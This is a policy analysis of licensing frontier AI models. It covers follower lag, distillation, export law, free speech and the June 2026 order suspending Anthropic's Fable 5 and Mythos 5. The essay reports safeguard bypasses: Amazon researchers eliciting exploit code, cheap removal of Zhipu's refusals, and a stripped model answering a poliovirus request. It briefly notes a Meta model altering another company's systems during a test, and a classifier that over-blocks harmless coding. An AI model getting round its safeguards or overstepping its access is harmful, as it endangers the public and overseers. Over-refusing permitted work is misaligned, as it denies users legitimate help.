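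The lag is probably longer in automated AI research than on benchmarks. Automating research takes chips, both to run many copies of a model and to test their ideas in experiments. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Someone who downloads a model as good as a leading company's still lacks the chips to do that company's research with it.

### Independent training

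The fall in training costs that Toner describes comes from better chips and methods that need less computation. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that this fall has two simultaneous effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given capability. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders can reach capabilities that nobody else has yet.

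If a leader uses R times as much computation as a follower, and the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can match the leader's present model after ln R / ln g years. When R is 10, this lag is 2.1 years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. Faster progress shortens the lag, but the follower never catches up, because the leader benefits from the same improvements and still uses ten times as much computation.

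The actual lags are much shorter than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models' scores, 148 and 150, are close enough that the difference could be chance, and K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Even if the computation needed fell tenfold every year, the formula would give a lag of slightly more than a year. Either the estimates of computation are far off, or Moonshot gained from something besides the general fall in the computation needed, such as unusually good engineering or use of the leaders' models.

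Followers might also catch up because progress can come from methods other than bigger pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. While progress depended on making that stage bigger, regulators could find the leading developers by looking for the largest stocks of chips and energy. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected many more companies to reach the frontier if progress came from other methods, such as training models to reason. Moonshot's latest model is some evidence for this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that it has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This cut the lag at release from 95 days to 64. Scale still matters,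 though, since Kimi K3 itself was an enormous model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

A licence on the leading developer does not slow others who train their own models independently. A release licence affects only what the leader sells, and a training licence would give followers time to catch up while the leader waited. A rule that identifies dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them may also miss some. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's June proposal.

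### Distillation and the accusation against Moonshot

Distilling a stronger model is much cheaper than learning by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Leading developers try to detect and block customers who distil their models, with mixed success.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite American export controls, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of it.

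That is plausible, but the scores do not prove it. A company that trained a model without copying, and worked harder on programming and office tasks than on exploits, would get similar results. The dates also limit how much Claude Fable 5 could have contributed. According to Raschka, it was available from about 9 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Anthropic switched Claude Fable 5 off for part of that time. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had at most five weeks. That may be enough time to collect answers for the final stage of training, but it is far too short to build the whole model from them. Answers from older Claude models could have played a larger part.

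By October Moonshot could evidently build a model that was skilled at hacking. Maier describes how the company measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. If The Decoder is right about the filters, Moonshot must have gained that ability mainly through its own training or from a less guarded model. Because of the reduction, K3.1 Pro may be much further behind at hacking than its general lag of 64 days suggests, at least until someone trains the ability back in.

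Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese developers some time, but the public evidence does not show how much. The amount matters a great deal for a licence, because a release hold also delays followers who depend on distillation. Hedlin proposes that the leading closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to distil their models. A hold would then delay those companies too.

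### Published research and stolen weights

Ideas also spread through scientific papers, open-source code and employees who change jobs. Competitors benefit even from just knowing that a method works, because they can then decide where to put their effort. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024 and described the training only in outline. In January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's measure, DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with a paper that described the method in detail.

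The licences proposed so far cover models, not research papers. A hold on a model's release might keep competitors from learning that a method works, but only if the developer says nothing about the model in the meantime. A ban on publishing the research would have to cover universities as well as companies, and would keep useful findings from people who work on safety. It could not stop foreign laboratories from publishing their own research.

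Only theft can reduce the lag to zero, because the thief gets the model itself. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and a government that stole a frontier model might keep it secret rather than release it. A release licence does not prevent theft, but a training licence could help prevent it by requiring good security before the developer creates the weights.

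## What a licence can do about published weights

A government can control what its own developers publish. If a foreign developer catches up and publishes its weights, the government can still give orders to the companies that host, run or use the model. The third premise, that nobody can undo such a release, is true only of the files themselves.

### Before, during and after publication

A release licence can stop an American company from publishing weights because the company has offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which planned in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of the model that had altered another company's systems during a test. He sees no reason to exempt the new version from rigorous testing just because anyone will be able to download it.

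A licence could also set separate rules for selling access to a model and for releasing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with a risk assessment determining how open a model should be. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, describes staged releases, in which vetted researchers might get the weights before the public does. Officials could let a company sell access to a model immediately, then decide whether to allow release of the weights after seeing how people used it.

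Officials would have to test the model without its safeguards, because an attacker can remove them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives an example from a congressional report. Removing safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Safety requirements for open-weight models can still be useful, despite what some people conclude, because officials can strip the safeguards themselves and judge what the model can do without them. MacCarthy instead defends the requirements by arguing that users can strip the safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This argument is weaker, because the developer of a closed model can notice the misuse and close the account.

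An American licence cannot stop a company in China from publishing weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights, and the licences now under discussion would have given American officials no power to stop it in that time. The officials could only have put pressure on the company, for instance through its supply of chips or its access to American customers.

Published weights are easy to copy. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk and takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Some releases do not depend on a central hosting site. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a network in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another.

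Running the model is much harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. NTIA expects large and heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres, which the law can regulate. Some companies run a model themselves and sell its answers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* mentions large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. These companies know which models they offer and could withdraw one quickly. Others rent out bare machines on which customers install whatever they like, and may not know that a customer is running a banned model unless the law requires them to check.

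| Whom the law addresses | What it can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, before publication | Tests, a delay or a refusal | Stolen or leaked weights |
| Hosting site | Removal of the files | Earlier downloads, foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Company selling access to the model | Withdrawal, or customer checks and logs | Similar companies abroad |
| Company renting out machines | Customer checks | What customers install, unless the company inspects it |
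| Business user | An end to use, or disclosure | Renamed models that the business does not recognise |
| Private owner with enough hardware | Deletion, in theory | Nearly every copy |

### A company choosing a supplier

Tony Peng, the reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, predicted that a ban would stop only legitimate users, but it would stop most of them. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told congressional investigators that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Both companies have lawyers, auditors and reputations to protect, so they would presumably obey a ban.

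Some businesses might break a ban without knowing it. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warn that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere built the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor on one from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that spending figures can also reveal little about how widely American businesses use the models. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had paid Chinese developers nothing.

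A ban on business use might still prevent some harm. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A government might also not want its companies to depend on a rival country's technology. But these are risks of companies like Airbnb relying on a Chinese supplier. Someone who wanted to use Qwen to attack a hospital could still do so if Airbnb were banned from using it.

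### A determined attacker

MacCarthy replied to Peng that American law can reach the hosting sites and cloud companies an attacker needs. He also argues that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, making it as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software.

Suppose a criminal gang wants to use a banned model of Kimi K3's size. It can download a copy from a foreign site or a file-sharing network, so closing the American sites would delay it by perhaps a day. Finding 64 accelerators is harder. The gang could use a provider abroad, rent American machines under a false name, or make do with a smaller model on its own computers. Each option costs money or leaves a trace, and the smaller model may not be good enough. A ban would therefore make the attack harder, but a gang with money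 and patience could still get around it.

The dark web is a poor comparison for MacCarthy's purpose. Ordinary companies may find such a market unattractive, but the professional criminals a ban is meant to stop already buy there. His examples of what people trade on it include stolen credit cards and the means to carry out cyberattacks.

A recent case shows that American law can have little effect on some attacks. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would have hindered this attacker only if the operation had relied in some way on an American company.

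Unskilled people are easier to deter because they depend on someone else to publish a version of the model without safeguards. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered because someone had removed its safeguards. Hosting sites could take such versions down. This would not affect a business user such as Airbnb, but it would inconvenience security researchers. Copies would survive elsewhere, but some people would not find them or would download a useless imitation.

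Banning American companies from hosting a model could make criminal use harder to detect. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to a model are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. If American companies may host Kimi K3, some attackers will use it through them, and those companies can watch for suspicious requests and report them. A congressional ban would send those attackers somewhere with fewer controls. Requiring providers to check customers and monitor use might prevent more attacks than a ban, at least while foreign providers offer the model to anyone who pays.

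Peng is right about companies and largely right about well-resourced attackers. MacCarthy's argument applies best to unskilled or impatient people. Such people probably account for a larger share of the danger from biological weapons than from hacking, because professional hackers already have their own skills and tools, and one successful novice could start a pandemic.

### The dispute over Chinese models, July to November 2026

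Officials had considered acting against Chinese models well before Kimi K3. The Chinese news site Guancha, relaying an Axios report, describes several ideas from 2025. One was an executive order that would have let American companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for data breaches. The Commerce Department also circulated a draft rule based on its powers over technology supply chains, but officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation stopped it.

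Kimi K3 revived these efforts. On 20 July, four days after Moonshot announced the model, Axios reported that the administration was again looking for ways to discourage its use. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, which might deter companies without an outright ban. The same day, Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that downloadable weights could make a full ban nearly impossible to enforce.

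Another option was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. By 24 July, Washington seemed certain to add some, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). The list restricts what people may export to a company, and downloading a file from that company is not an export to it. Zhipu is already on the list, and its weights are still free to download. ChinaTechNews therefore overstates the legal effect of a listing when it writes that one would effectively block American access to a company's technology without a licence. A listing might still deter American businesses from dealing with the company.

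Also on 24 July, dozens of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and DoorDash signed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI held back at first but joined over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business of selling access to closed models.

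Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his aim. He preferred mandatory testing of capable models, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities.

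This position is consistent, although it also suits Anthropic. A ban on business use restricts the wrong people, whereas a test at least concerns the dangerous capability. But a test needs a consequence for a model that fails. The government can forbid publication of an American model, but for a Chinese model whose weights are already public, it has only the measures against hosts, cloud companies and users, which have the weaknesses Peng describes. Amodei answers that testing would have to be global.

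The administration took a different approach in August, apparently leaving open-weight models out of its voluntary review. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the exemption is for open models made by American companies. MacCarthy takes the exemption to include Chinese models too, but by Ramkumar's account those would be outside the review anyway, because the review applies only to closed American models. Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reports that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities advance sharply.

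These accounts rest on unnamed sources. Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld a seven-page version of the framework, dated 31 July, in a freedom-of-information lawsuit. If the accounts are right, the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the review omits the models that most need checking before release.

By November, officials were considering disclosure instead. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes a plan to make companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The duty would fall on American users, whom the law can reach, rather than on Chinese developers. Customers who dislike Chinese AI could go elsewhere. But a company can disclose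 only what it knows, so a renamed model could escape the duty as easily as a ban, and hackers would not disclose their use.

Two days later, on 20 November, the House chairmen published their own report. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises its twelve recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a national effort to build American open-weight ones. The proposed bars apply to users that government can identify and inspect, such as a power company, which can keep a Chinese model out of its control room even if anyone can download it.

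### What a restriction on open weights would cost

The July letter makes both an economic and a security case for open weights. A company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data to itself, can adapt the model, and does not depend on one supplier's prices. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute notes that competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that anyone can build specialised software around an open model, whereas a closed model's provider will build only a few such tools. It also warns that a ban on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

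Losing Chinese models would hurt American companies because they lack a good domestic substitute. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen accept this and so want to build an alternative. The Manhattan Institute suggests a trade that would amount to a limited release licence. The leading American developers that accepted it would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, and in return would regularly publish the weights of capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations.

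The security case for open models is that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. Signatories who make this case argue that open models let many teams look for flaws, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. These are real benefits. A small hospital or a foreign water company may not be among the trusted partners that get early access to a closed model, and a security researcher may need a model that does not refuse to write an exploit.

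Equal access may still favour attackers. thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that defenders need a better model than attackers, or at least an earlier one, because attackers can do a great deal of damage while defenders are still repairing flaws. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. For hacking, a reasonable compromise would be to give defenders the closed model first and publish the weights after they have had time to make repairs. A licence could require this of American developers, but foreign ones would have to adopt it voluntarily.

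### Export rules for published weights

The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to "published" software and technology, meaning material that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. If the government controls the export of a model's weights, the developer needs a licence to send them to a customer in a restricted country, but ordinarily does not need one to post them online for anyone to download.

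In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls from AI chips to model weights. Shortly before the announcement, CEPA's *Biden’s Final Global Chip Controls Target China and Allies* reported that the rules would govern how many American chips and which weights companies could deploy in different countries. The control on weights covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. It would therefore have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved. The rule was thus based on the second and third premises, since it gave up control of a capability once anybody had published it.

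The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. Gomes compares the exemption for published weights to restricting access to a factory while posting the blueprints online. But the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, and it has long controlled some published encryption software. A narrower exemption could stop an American company from publishing weights, but it would do nothing about weights from China.

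To keep foreign weights out, the government would need the power to restrict their import or their use by businesses. The supply-chain powers behind the shelved draft rule come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but a 1988 amendment stops the president from using the Act to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this amendment when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using Kimi K3 could argue that the model's weights are information too.

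### Free speech and the encryption cases

The First Amendment protects Americans' right to publish, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it is published. If publishing weights is speech, a release licence for open-weight models is a prior restraint. Selling access to a closed model looks more like an ordinary service, so the First Amendment objection to licensing it is weaker.

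The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, officials told him he needed a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

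These decisions are weaker precedents than supporters of open weights sometimes suggest. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules before a larger panel could decide. The Sixth Circuit noted that the government may regulate code for what it does, and sent its case back to the lower court. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting or linking to a program for unlocking DVDs, even though many other websites had copies.

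Weights also differ from source code, which people write and read, because almost nobody can learn anything by reading billions of numbers. The Bernstein panel expressly left open whether object code, the machine-readable form of a program, had the same protection as source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

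An article in Lawfare argues instead that large language models have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and model it. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule no broader than necessary. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, doubts that a model's outputs are communications from one person to another, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

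The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 helps MacCarthy's argument. Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but upheld the law on national security grounds, so Congress can sometimes act against American companies that distribute a foreign product. But a downloaded model, unlike TikTok, doesn't depend on updates or a constant connection to a server.

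In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to make a refusal final, and prove that the film lacks protection. The Bernstein panel objected that the encryption rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no prompt court review. A three-month hold with clear criteria and a quick appeal would be much easier to defend than an indefinite refusal, which might gain only a few more months.

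## The United States licence requirement for two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before offering its two newest models to foreigners. The requirement lasted 18 days, during which Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their models. A licensing authority would impose roughly the same requirement on all American AI companies.

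### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

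Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays David Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export law as a last resort after the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and complains that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

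The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed on sale.

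Anthropic's tests suggest that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against it.

Officials may also have acted because they feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, according to a single-source report mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use anyway.

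### What Anthropic changed

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement.

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks in the two weeks before. Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could hardly use that as a standard for its own model.

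The most concrete change was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which CyberScoop expects will make Fable harder to use for defence. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. If other models could already do what the technique unlocked, the new classifier did little to hinder attackers.

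Anthropic also promised government evaluators early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
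- how easily someone could turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

A bypass would score low on capability if it gave users only what a downloadable model can already do. A licensing authority that used this scale would therefore become more lenient as open-weight models improved, much as the Biden administration's control on model weights would have.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

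Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

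Lutnick cited two legal powers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give some basis for worrying about military intelligence use, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

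Both powers concern exports, and a hosted model never leaves the developer's servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such access under export law, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

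Commerce's best argument is probably that access to the model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could distil the model. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule expressly excludes even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to source code. Distillation may be more useful to a competitor than reverse engineering, but no existing rule clearly treats it as a release.

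Rozenshtein suggests a different argument the government could make. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be technology. That theory would cover dangerous answers but not harmless ones, such as help with a spreadsheet. To justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably prevent dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

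No court settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued in June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once Commerce restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Congress could avoid the problem by writing a licence requirement into law. Without a new statute, officials' power over access to closed models is doubtful, and they have even less power over open-weight models because export rules generally exempt published material.

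### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back the wider release. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

This worked much like a release licence, although OpenAI was complying with a request, not an order. The request may have been harder to refuse because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats the two cases as uses of the same authority, but OpenAI was not under an export order.

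The delay lasted only a few weeks. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July, and Willison quotes a report that the company's annualised revenue had by then risen 35% in the quarter, to more than $40 billion. OpenAI might have earned more with an earlier launch, but the delay evidently did not ruin the model's commercial prospects.

### Measured switching

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares developers' weekly shares of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, in the middle of the second week.

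| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The analysis concludes that Z.ai's GLM models took the business Anthropic lost. The figures are only weak evidence that the order caused this loss. Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, but MiniMax, a Chinese developer not subject to the order, lost 4.3. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and a popular new model could have taken users from both companies regardless of the order.

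The daily figures also point to the launch as the cause. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, Z.ai's traffic was slightly below its usual level. It rose about fivefold on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new model. The older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, according to the same figures. That would be nearly 2% of all traffic, so the zeros in the table are probably wrong and overstate Z.ai's rise.

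Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last full week of the ban, compared with roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before it released Fable, while total traffic on the site was growing quickly. Most of its customers apparently stayed and used its older models. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so they had had little time to come to depend on it.

Fable's price also gave many customers a reason to avoid it that had nothing to do with the government. It cost $50 per million tokens of output, according to Gordon (2026), against $3.48 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Willison cites card payments by companies that use the finance firm Ramp. In July, after Fable's return, 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8, and Fable came third, behind Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3%. He thinks the price explains Fable's low share.

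None of these figures shows what attackers did.

### Advertising and foreign reactions

Rival developers used the ban to advertise their models, but it is a much weaker explanation for the models themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite three releases as replies to Washington: GLM-5.2, Fugu Ultra from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen. "None of this was coincidence," they write. But developers rarely build such systems in a few days, and a Sakana spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental", according to a later article in The Next Web (2026).

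Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Fugu is a model that sends parts of a task to other models and combines their work. If one supplier cuts off access, Fugu can use the rest. This helps against an order like June's, which affected a single company, but less against a licence covering every leading American developer. Sakana planned to add open models and more of its own later. Fugu did not offer a way around the June order, because its pool of models did not include Fable or Mythos.

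The Chinese security company 360 unveiled a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, which its founder called China's version of Mythos. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a "Fable-class" model before the first quarter of 2027, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both remarks are also at least partly advertising, but Tang's forecast implies a lag of less than seven months, which is close to the measured lags.

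Foreign governments worried more about dependence than about the models' safety. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts French President Emmanuel Macron's warning that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, and compares the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, and that possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. If the comparison holds, some governments will invest in alternatives even without another such order from Washington.

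CEPA goes further, claiming that European and Asian customers are already looking to less erratic suppliers. Some may be, but the OpenRouter figures show no exodus from Anthropic. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis cautions Europeans against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at allies. Lutnick singled out foreigners, but Americans lost the models too, and the government restored foreign access to Fable within three weeks.

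### From one order to a general licence

The order worked as a means of controlling a single company. Anthropic obeyed within hours and added a safeguard. According to Sacks, it had refused an earlier request. Even the shortest estimate of the general lag is 64 days, so a foreign developer was unlikely to publish a model equal to Fable or Mythos before the order ended. By the earlier calculation, the order could have delayed access to any capabilities unique to those two models by up to 18 days.

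But the order applied only to Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government did not plan similar controls on comparable models. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 to do what had alarmed officials, so the order did not delay access to that capability. The trusted partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to it for two weeks.

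Unlike the June requirement, a general licence would cover OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, so users could not simply switch to another new American model if officials refused to license the one they wanted. In June they had plenty of American substitutes, including Anthropic's older models. The episode may therefore understate how many users would turn to Chinese models if a general licence kept the best American ones off the market for months.

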